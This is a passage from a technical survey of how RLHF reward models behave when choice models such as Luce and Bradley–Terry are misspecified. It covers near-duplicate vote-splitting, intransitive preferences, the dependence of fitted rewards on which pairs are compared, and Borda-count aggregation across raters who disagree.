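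*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model's scores depend on which responses the developer sampled, because the model scores each response relative to the others in its training data. The paper says this is likely to matter more when developers repeatedly collect data from an updated policy.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, provides some evidence that responses sampled in the ordinary way vary too little for alignment methods to learn common human preferences. This finding doesn't show how often raters are indifferent between the similar responses in a set, which determines whether they split their votes.

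### Does ranking the responses help?

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices, and leave the idea for future work. Their own example shows that the result depends on what the raters report. If raters name only the winner, each type-1 response beats the type-2 response in 30% of sets and loses to it in 40%, so the pairs have the same bias as the original choices. Splitting winner feedback into pairs is safe when IIA holds, which it doesn't in this example.

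Full rankings contain the missing information. The 60% who want type 1 put both type-1 responses above the type-2 response, and the other 40% put both below it. After rank-breaking, each type-1 response beats the type-2 response 60% of the time, however many copies of either type are in the set.

| Feedback on two type-1 responses and one type-2 response | Model | Fitted odds of type 1 over type 2 |
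|---|---|---|
| Winner | Luce | 0.75 |
| Winner, split into pairs | Bradley–Terry | 0.75 |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 2 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | Bradley–Terry | 1.5 |
| None (raters compare one response of each type directly) | Bradley–Terry | 1.5 |

The exact Plackett–Luce likelihood gets the order right but exaggerates the gap. When a type-1 rater puts the type-2 response last, that response loses twice, first in a choice among three responses and then in a choice between two. The likelihood counts the second loss as new evidence, although it follows from the same taste as the first. Rank-breaking wastes some information when Plackett–Luce is true, but it is more accurate in this example.

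Its main drawback is that raters spend time ordering responses they can barely tell apart. It may also make training less effective. In Tang and Feng's experiments, DPO on all the pairs from rankings of the top two responses won 29.6% of the time on Arena-Hard, three points less than ordinary DPO and six less than a loss that used the same rankings without splitting them into pairs. As in their other experiments, a single reward model produced the rankings, so the results show the harm from splitting but not its benefit when raters are mixed.

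### Models that allow for similarity

Developers can also keep winner feedback and change the choice model. In a nested logit, a group of $m$ equally good responses with utility $u$ competes with the rest as if it were one option with weight

$$m^{\lambda} e^{u}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is Luce's model, in which two copies have twice the weight of one. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the copies together count as a single response. In the example, the two type-1 responses win 60% of the time between them, so the fitted gap in favour of type 1 is

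$$\log 1.5 - \lambda \log 2.$$

The reward model therefore ranks type 1 higher if $\lambda$ is below about 0.58. But if every set has the same composition, the choices determine only this combination of $\lambda$ and the gap, so the developer can't estimate both. Adding some sets with one response of each type would make both estimable.

Grouping responses is also harder than grouping buses. Two answers may give the same advice in different tones, while a third shares the first one's tone but gives different advice. Tang and Feng list the nested logit as one model developers could use to train language models, but don't test it. They do test a model in which a response's chance of winning depends only on its rank within the set. That model doesn't assume IIA either, but it wouldn't help here because it requires the top-ranked response to be the most popular one, which in the example is the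 type-2 response.

The model that Seshadri and colleagues used to test IIA has a separate context effect for each option on every other, so it does not require responses to be grouped. It can reproduce both the pairs and the sets of three in the example if each type-1 response halves the other's weight. For 100 responses it has 9,899 free parameters, where Luce's model has 99. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size cannot identify these parameters, so a developer who always shows four responses would have to vary the number to estimate them.

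Even then, it is unclear which number to use as the reward. If a response's own utility and its effect on each of the others all rise by the same amount, every response in any set that contains it gains equally, so no choice probability changes. Seshadri and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring each option's effects on the others to average zero, but the policy would depend on this convention. In the example, the convention gives type-1 responses a utility advantage of log 2.1, although raters prefer them by only 1.5 to one in pairs.

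Since a language model keeps generating new responses, a usable version would also have to predict these effects from the text. *DeepHalo*, a network by Zhang and colleagues, computes them from the features of the options. It can represent competition between similar options as a negative effect of each on the other. However, the developer has to limit the order of the interactions, because the number of interactions can grow exponentially with the number of options.

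A correlated probit model replaces Luce's independent Gumbel noise with normal noise that can be correlated across responses. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that choices from sets of three are enough to learn the correlations. They tested the model by predicting a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. In a simulation where all items were equally popular but tastes were strongly correlated, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for Luce's model. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, its accuracy ranged from one percentage point below that of Luce's model to two points above.

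Their guarantee needs on the order of $\gamma^{-24} n^2/\varepsilon^2$ rankings for $n$ items and an error of $\varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest order of any three items. Three items have six possible orders, so $\gamma$ is at most 1/6 and the factor $\gamma^{-24}$ is at least $6^{24}$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$. The factor is much larger when some responses are near-duplicates, which is when the correlations matter most, because raters almost never place a third response between two copies and $\gamma$ is therefore close to zero.

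### Removing or down-weighting near-duplicates

The simplest remedy is to keep near-duplicates out of the sets. In Xu and colleagues' example, removing one of the two type-1 responses restores the correct order. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Reddit comments, removes near-duplicates and then rejects any comment whose similarity to one already chosen is 0.8 or more. The Community Alignment dataset instead uses negatively correlated sampling, which makes the responses to a prompt differ more than independent samples would. But a developer who filters heavily will learn little about small differences between good answers, and those may be the differences a well-trained policy still has to learn.

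Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, keep the near-duplicates and reduce their influence. Their method is for pairwise comparisons, where a duplicate can do harm once there are three kinds of response. In their example, raters with three different utilities compare responses $a$, $b$ and $c$. Overall, $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and $c$ beats $a$ 55% of the time. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the standard fit orders the responses by their average win rates, so $a$ comes first with 54% and $b$ second with 50%. If an exact copy of $c$ is added, $b$ usually beats it and $a$ usually loses to it, so $b$'s average rises to 55% and $a$'s falls to 51%. The reward model then ranks $b$ first, although no rater's opinion has changed.

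To prevent this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. They measure closeness between the responses' embeddings. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. A response and its near-copy roughly split the weight that one would have had alone, so adding the copy hardly changes the weighted win rates. The researchers prove that the fitted rewards change as little as desired if the copy is close enough to the original.

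Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater, which gave different weights to food, art and romance. The standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest after they added near-duplicates. The weighted version gave each topic roughly the same reward in both cases. They say that the test doesn't show how common such duplicates are, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly by topic.

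The theorem also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, whereas in typical preference data each response appears only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one option, but this again requires deciding which responses belong together. If all raters shared one utility and obeyed IIA, the weighted fit would still approach the right rewards, but with more error than the standard fit, because it gives some valid comparisons little influence. A response that resembles no other gets a large weight, so the rewards depend heavily on the results of comparisons with it.

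The guarantee also requires that responses with similar embeddings have similar utilities for every rater. This is plausible for paraphrases, but two medical answers that differ only in dose can have nearly the same embedding and very different value to the person who asked.

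## Are pairwise comparisons safe from these failures?

Pairwise comparisons prevent vote-splitting, because raters never see a third response that could divide a majority. They also can't reveal a failure of IIA, which concerns choices from sets of different sizes. But the Bradley–Terry model also predicts how the results for different pairs are related, and raters' choices can violate those predictions. When they do, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

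### Odds have to multiply

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences in utility, so the odds for any three responses must multiply:

$$\text{odds}(A \text{ over } C) = \text{odds}(A \text{ over } B) \times \text{odds}(B \text{ over } C).$$

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7/3 in each case. Under Luce's model, A must then beat C with odds of 49/9, or 84.5% of the time. If raters instead prefer A to C 75% or 95% of the time, no utilities can reproduce all three results.

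The rule is sufficient as well as necessary for utilities to exist. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) states it in terms of log-odds, which must add up to zero around every triple. When they don't, the log-odds still split in exactly one way into a part that comes from utilities and a cyclic part that no utilities can explain.

Some conditions weaker than the product rule allow other noise curves. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The product rule requires A to beat C 85.7% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least 80% of the time, and weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%. A cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, violates all three conditions.

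Most preference datasets can't test any of this for particular responses, because each response appears in only one comparison.

### Noise can produce cycles too

A few cycles in the data are weak evidence against the model. Suppose a rater has the utilities from the first example and judges each of the three pairs once, with fresh noise each time. The rater's answers form a cycle about 15% of the time. Under the product rule, the two directions are equally likely, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 equals 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845. A better test is therefore whether cycles among the same three responses go in one direction more often than the other.

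Raters can be quite inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If all pairs were equally hard and the two judgements were independent, 68% agreement would mean that each person picks the answer they usually favour about 80% of the time.

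Cycles can also come from a mixture of consistent opinions. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that a single decision-maker can also draw on several consistent orders.

Some win rates can't come from such a mixture. In any ranking of three responses, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2 in any mixture of rankings. Condorcet's example reaches exactly 2. If each statement were true 70% of the time, the sum would be 2.1, and some individual raters would have to have intransitive preferences.

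Preferences could form a cycle if raters judge different pairs by different criteria. They might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using cycles to measure how consistent annotators of text are, but notes that this assumes fixed criteria. If the question is vague, such as "Which is better?", a cycle need not be a mistake.

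### How often do human preferences break the rule?

The largest direct test uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) analysed about 1.5 million votes on 129 chatbots. Using half of the votes, they fitted a model that allows cycles. This model improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half by more than chance would explain (p = 0.001).

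The violation seems to be small, though. Elo ratings, which update Bradley–Terry utilities after every vote, predicted the next vote with an average log loss of 0.661, compared with 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. A model that allows cycles also scored 0.661, and a table of win rates for all 8,256 pairs scored 0.662. Lack of data doesn't explain why these more flexible models did no better, since each chatbot took part in about 23,000 votes.

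But these results are about chatbots, not individual responses. A chatbot's win rate is an average over many prompts, which could hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt. Averaging can also make win rates break the product rule even if raters obey it at every prompt, when the gap between two chatbots varies from prompt to prompt.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare every pair of four AI-generated images. The released data contain no cycles within any designer's judgements of a prompt. We would expect some cycles if each comparison had fresh noise. But the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, so they may have resolved any inconsistencies.

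Majority votes of five designers formed cycles on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would produce them on 21%. The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise, and that the results rule out factions. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because if every designer held one of two opposite rankings, the majority of five would always match one of them and there would be no cycles.

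For text, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that cycles typically arise from near ties, subjective tasks and disagreement between annotators. Its developers classify about three quarters of their pairs as objective and find that cycles are concentrated in the rest. They correct or down-weight labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This may improve training, but the cleaned data can no longer show how often people's choices violate Luce's model.

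AI judges may be less consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models on sets of choices such as moral dilemmas and, in nearly all cases, found violations of strong stochastic transitivity beyond what noise would explain. This matters to developers who replace raters with AI judges, but it isn't evidence of how people choose.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward function can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. They also show that, for a fixed number of raters (at least three), the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, even when each rater draws a ranking from the Plackett–Luce model with bounded weights.

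However, the choice probabilities behind those rankings obey the product rule exactly. With enough raters for each pair, the majorities would follow the utilities and the cycles would disappear. The theorem is a problem for reward models if the rankings are the firm opinions of the only people who matter. If the rankings are noisy samples from a larger population, the theorem implies only that a small panel can't rank many similar responses reliably.

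### What the fit estimates when the model is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what a reward model learns when the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified. For a single prompt, let $\omega(a,b)$ be the true probability that raters prefer $a$ to $b$, and let $q(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between those two responses. Up to constants, the expected training loss is

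$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} q(a,b)\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(\omega(a,b)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\Big),$$

where each term is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities. With unlimited data, the fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with more weight on the pairs that raters compared more often. This closest model is called the projection. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the weights don't affect the answer, because one set of rewards makes every term zero. If it is false, reducing the error on one pair can increase it on another, and the weights determine the compromise.

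Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets with the same projection, only one of which obeyed the model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the fitted rewards approached the projection in both cases, so stable rewards are not evidence that the model is right. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was true, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was false.

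They also show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when the winning and losing responses to each prompt are statistically independent. A developer can arrange this by taking all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one. The fitted reward for a response is then the log of the ratio between its probability under the strong model and its probability under the weak one. Bradley–Terry fits this data perfectly, but the reward reflects the difference between the two models and may have little to do with what raters value. Producing winners by editing the losers breaks the independence, so Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may be misspecified for such data.

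### Changing the pairs can change the winner

Suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. There is no cycle, since A beats both of the others, and these numbers can arise even if every rater is consistent. For example, 45% of raters could rank the responses A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A, 10% rank them A, C, B and 5% rank them B, A, C. But the product rule requires odds of 11 to one for A over C, and the actual odds are only 1.5 to one.

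The table gives the projection for several ways of dividing the comparisons, with C's utility set to zero.

| Share of comparisons: A–B, A–C, B–C | Utility of A | Utility of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.96 | 1.25 | B |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.10 | 1.10 | tie |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.16 | 1.04 | A |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 2.40 | 2.20 | A |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.41 | 2.20 | B |

The raters are the same in every row. If the reference policy produces each response equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the first row leads to a policy that produces B about 19 times as often as A. The third row leads to one that produces A about three times as often as B.

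With only three responses, strong stochastic transitivity would keep the best one in first place whatever the shares. With more responses, that condition isn't enough. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players in which each does at least as well as the next against every opponent. The second player beats the third 60% of the time, but if only four of the ten possible pairs play, the fit ranks the third above the second, however many games those pairs play.

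Developers often sample both responses independently from the current policy. In that case there is a simple rule for the order. Let $q(b)$ be the probability that the policy produces $b$. If each response has its own reward, the loss is smallest when, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_b q(b)\,\omega(a,b) = \sum_b q(b)\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

The left side is $a$'s average win rate against the policy's responses. The right side rises with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. The fit therefore ranks responses by average win rate, as Tang and colleagues prove. (This is closely related to the Borda count.)

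The ranking then depends on the policy. In the example, B comes first if the policy produces C more than one seventh of the time, because B does so well against C, and otherwise A comes first. As with vote-splitting, a round of training can therefore reverse the next ranking. Once the policy produces B and almost never C, the next reward model ranks A first. The near-duplicates in Procaccia and colleagues' example changed the ranking in the same way.

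### More data converges to the wrong target

The sample complexity results mean something different when the model is false. If pairs are chosen in a fixed way, the estimate still converges as the number of comparisons grows, but it converges to the projection. A confidence set that shrinks around the projection can exclude every reward function that would rank the responses as the developer intends. Pessimism does not prevent this, because it accounts only for uncertainty from limited data.

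Choosing pairs adaptively also changes the values that the estimates converge to. An algorithm that selects close contests would mostly compare A with B in the example. Once those comparisons make up more than 60% of the total, with the rest divided equally, A overtakes B. If the model were true, the same choices would only make the estimates more precise. Chen and colleagues' method of improving the opponent in stages also changes the pairs, so its guarantee depends on the preference model as well as on exploration.

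Chatbot Arena already pairs chatbots of similar strength more often than random pairing would. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two chatbots in a vote.

A developer can fix the target by deciding in advance how much each pair should count and weighting the comparisons accordingly. This makes the estimate noisier when rare pairs get large weights, and it can't supply information about pairs that raters never compared. The developer also still has to decide which opponents should matter.

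### If only the noise curve is wrong

The product rule can fail even if raters share one utility. Suppose they choose according to

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = F\big(u(a)-u(b)\big),$$

where $F$ is an increasing curve other than the logistic. For example, raters might follow the Bradley–Terry model 90% of the time and click at random the other 10%. A utility gap of 1 then looks like a gap of 0.89 to someone who assumes the logistic curve, while a gap of 5 looks like 2.8. Random clicks hide large gaps in particular, because they account for most of the worse response's wins.

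If the developer samples responses independently, the fitted rewards still rank them in order of utility. A response with higher utility is more likely to beat any given opponent, so its average win rate is also higher. With other ways of choosing pairs, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose A's utility is 5 above C's and raters compare the two directly, while B's is 4 above C's and raters compare only neighboring responses in a chain from B to C, each one unit apart. The fit puts A 2.8 above C and B 3.5 above C, so it ranks B above A.

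Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only needs to rank them correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward would lead to the same choice. The logistic curve is therefore optional, and they propose using an ordinary binary classifier instead. Correct ranking isn't enough for training with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy also depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

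Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that a developer can find the right policy without knowing the curve. The method replaces the coefficient $\beta$ with a fixed budget for how far the policy may move from the reference. For some $\beta$, the best policy $\pi$ within that budget satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_\pi(x,y) + \lambda(x),$$

where $h_\pi$ is the same log-ratio of policy to reference as in DPO. As there, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels from every comparison. The unknown curve absorbs $\beta$, since stretching the curve has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. So the developer can search for the policy and the curve together. This recovers the reward only up to a scale and a shift for each prompt, but the budget then determines the policy.

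The curve can be recovered because utility gaps add up. If raters prefer A to B as often as B to C, the two gaps must be equal, whatever the curve's shape. The gap between A and C is then twice as large, and the win rate of A over C gives the curve's height at that doubled gap. Kallus proves that gaps that vary enough rule out every distortion except a change of scale.

One version of the method finds the best increasing curve for each candidate policy. Kallus proves that it converges to the right policy, but notes that its loss can be rough and so hard to optimise. Another version estimates the curve by regressing choices on the policy's implied gaps. Both assume that one curve applies to all prompts and pairs, so they can't correct for raters who are noisier on long answers. Both still assume a utility, and any increasing curve then implies strong stochastic transitivity. The example with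 A, B and C violates this because A beats C less often than B does, so no increasing curve can fit it.

### Models without a utility

General preference models predict the result of each pair without giving each response a single reward. A simple version gives each response two numbers, $s$ and $t$, and sets

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(s_a t_b - s_b t_a\big).$$

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the score, so the two probabilities still add up to one. If we place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) contrasts this with the Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent cycles.

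It is less clear whether developers need this ability. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced the general preference model for language models and tested it on artificial cycles. The responses had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the quality used to choose the preferred response changed between pairs to complete a cycle. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that raters produce them.

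The extra flexibility also requires more data. In six datasets of games such as chess and tennis, Tang and colleagues found that the best rating system with one strength per player predicted results better than a model that allows cycles. The Bradley–Terry model was false in all six, but there was too little data to fit the richer model well. The richer model typically needed at least 1,000 times as many games as players to do better. Preference datasets are far sparser than that, so a general preference model has to rely even more on shared features than a reward model does.

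Without a reward, there is nothing for the policy to maximise in the usual way. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Without KL penalties, it solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, the solution is a single response if and only if that response beats every other by a majority. So in the example without a cycle, Nash learning produces A whichever pairs raters compared, if the model has learned all three probabilities correctly.

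If no response beats all the others, the policy mixes several. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The solution produces A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time, even though A wins 65% of the time on average against the other two and C wins only 50%. A policy that produced A more often would lose to one that always produced C, and Nash learning optimizes against the worst opponent, however unlikely users are to see that opponent's answers.

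Liu and colleagues see mixing as a benefit because it can preserve minority preferences that a reward model would suppress. But noise in a small panel's choices can also create cycles, and the policy would then mix responses for no good reason. If one response beats every other 51% of the time, however, the policy always chooses it, even if 49% of raters dislike it.

Finding the solution is also harder than maximising a reward, because the policy's opponent changes as the policy improves. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a method that makes the final policy converge by using extragradient steps, in which each player takes a trial step and then updates in response to where that step led. Such methods solve the game using the preference model's probabilities, so the model's errors on pairs that raters never compared carry over into the policy.

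## What does one reward model learn from raters who disagree?

A reward model fitted to raters who disagree learns how often each response wins, not how much people gain or lose from it. It can therefore give the highest reward to a response that leaves raters worse off on average, even if every rater follows Luce's model exactly and the data are unlimited.

### How often raters disagree, and why

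Most preference datasets combine the judgements on each pair of responses into one label, which hides any disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two of these datasets. They counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

| Dataset | Pairs | Raters per pair | Divided pairs | Pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite responses |
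|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 | 4 | 39% | 11% |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 | 3 to 5 | 24% | 15% |

On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues then read a sample of the divided pairs and classified the likely causes of disagreement, allowing several for each pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. In about a fifth of each sample, the prompt had more than one reasonable reading. They conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than careless rating.

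The rate of disagreement alone doesn't show that raters differ in taste. If every rater picked the favoured response 84% of the time, the figure that fits InstructGPT's agreement rate, four raters would disagree on about half of all pairs even if their tastes were the same. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, without asking the raters. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain as noise, but they aren't perfectly stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer much better preferred the same answer in a second session 74% of the time, compared with 59% for slight preferences.

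Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters sometimes have no preference and choose only because they are asked to. When they removed the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency across similar prompts, though, so a rater who saw a real difference between two of those prompts could look inconsistent. They also describe raters who disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. No consistency check can detect this kind of disagreement, because each rater would give the same answers if asked again, but clearer instructions might remove it.

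Existing datasets probably also miss some disagreement, because the responses in them are so alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and offered them responses chosen to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when language models wrote four responses in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Raters can't show that they want such a response when the set doesn't include one.

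Reward models largely fail to reflect disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, and by 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

### Why strong preferences count for little

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 2 units of utility, while the other 40% prefer B to A by 5. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins with probability

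$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.531.$$

A single reward model fitted to these choices gives A the higher reward, by log(0.531/0.469), or about 0.12. But the average utility of A minus that of B is

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8.$$

If the reference policy produces both responses equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the trained policy produces A 78% of the time. A policy trained on the average utilities would almost always produce B.

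The two calculations give different results because the logistic curve flattens. Raters with a gap of 2 pick their favourite 88% of the time. Raters with a gap of 5 pick theirs 99.3% of the time, so the extra three units of utility raise B's share among those raters by only 11 percentage points. Even if the minority preferred B by a thousand units, A would win 52.8% of the comparisons.

Near zero the curve is almost straight, so the problem nearly disappears. If we divide all the gaps by ten, B wins 51.9% of the time. The fitted reward is then 0.076 higher for B, close to the true average of 0.08. Noisier raters would therefore lead the developer to the better response, provided there were enough of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses in which doubling the noise reverses DPO's ranking of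 two of them, although nobody's utilities have changed.

### The fit ranks responses by Borda count

With more than two responses, the fitted order depends on how each one does against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. For $N$ possible responses, they define the Borda count of $a$ as its average chance of winning,

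$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b} P(a \text{ beats } b),$$

and prove that the fitted reward of $a$ is higher than that of $b$ exactly when its Borda count is higher. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every response any value. This is the same ordering by average win rate that Tang and colleagues proved for a misspecified Bradley–Terry model, now applied to raters with different utilities.

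If raters choose without noise, the Borda count for $a$ is its average percentile across raters. Each rater's percentile for $a$ is the share of responses that they like less than $a$, with ties counting half. A rater's favorite response therefore gets the same credit from that rater whether they like it slightly more or much more than the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving out the grant helps the majority slightly and greatly hurts the students who need it, but the Borda count mainly reflects the majority's preference for leaving it out.

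The fitted order does match average utility when raters' deviations from the average utility of each response are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. The difference between any two deviations is then symmetric around zero, so the majority and the average favour the same response. The theorem also requires that some disagreement remain possible near zero. Disagreement about length violates independence, because a rater who likes one long response unusually well will probably like other long responses too. In the example with A and B, the utility gaps are asymmetric because the larger group of raters has less at stake than the smaller one.

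Hidden context can also come from the raters' instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one for 4% of these prompts. Training on both kinds of judgement, without labels showing which criterion the rater had used, raised this to 25%.

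They also propose a reward model that estimates a distribution of utilities for each response. Developers can then penalise responses whose utility varies a lot. In one version, scoring each response by the low end of its distribution reduced the 25% to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The method must assume a form for the distributions, such as independent normal curves, because anonymous comparisons don't determine how much raters differ.

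### A third response can reverse the order of two others

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this with a language model that had to name a favourite colour. They simulated five groups of equal size, two of which preferred red to blue while the other three preferred blue. After RLHF on 2,048 simulated comparisons, the model almost always answered blue.

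They then added green to the options. The two groups that liked red ranked the colours red, green, blue, while the other three ranked them blue, red, green. No one had changed their mind about red and blue, but the model trained on the new comparisons almost always answered red.

| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
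| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

If the comparisons leave out green, the Bradley–Terry fit scores blue above red by log(3/2), or 0.41. If they include green and each pair is compared equally often, the fit scores red above blue by about 0.30. If the developer instead draws the two colours in each comparison independently, the order reverses only if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

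Raters in this experiment see only two colours at a time, so the reversal violates Arrow's version of IIA, not Luce's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained a model with a form of Nash learning, and its answer was blue in both cases.

Under Borda counting, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three groups that like blue falsely claim to prefer green to red, red's average falls to 40% and blue wins again.

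Red may be the right answer, though. Suppose everyone gives their three colours utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Red then has an average utility of 0.7 and blue only 0.6. The comparisons with green show that blue's supporters still quite like red, while red's supporters like blue least of all. The Borda count equals average utility whenever each rater's utilities are evenly spaced in this way. But it treats them as evenly spaced even when they aren't, and changing the mix of responses changes the spacing it implies.

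Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They used Luce's formula to estimate the utility of each answer for each political group, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of answers. On 306 questions, or 20%, some mix changed the order of the answers, and on 136 of those it changed which answer came first. These are estimates for survey answers rather than chatbot responses, but they show that the reversals can occur with preferences estimated from real data.

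The Borda count can also favour a compromise that few people want. In another of their examples, a third of raters value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium beats each of them 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda count.

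### Why anonymous choices can't reveal average utility

A better loss function can't solve the problem if the developer doesn't know who made which choice. In the example with A and B, A wins 53.1% of comparisons, just as it would if all raters preferred it by 0.12 in utility. Average utility is higher for B in the example and for A if all raters agree, but a dataset with one anonymous judgement per rater looks the same in both cases.

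Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably rank responses by average utility from such data, for any continuous model of noisy choice. They start with any population of raters, keep a fraction $1/\gamma$ of them for some large number $\gamma$, and multiply those raters' utilities by $\gamma$. They then replace everyone else with people who are indifferent between all responses. The average utilities stay the same, but as $\gamma$ grows, nearly all choices become coin flips.

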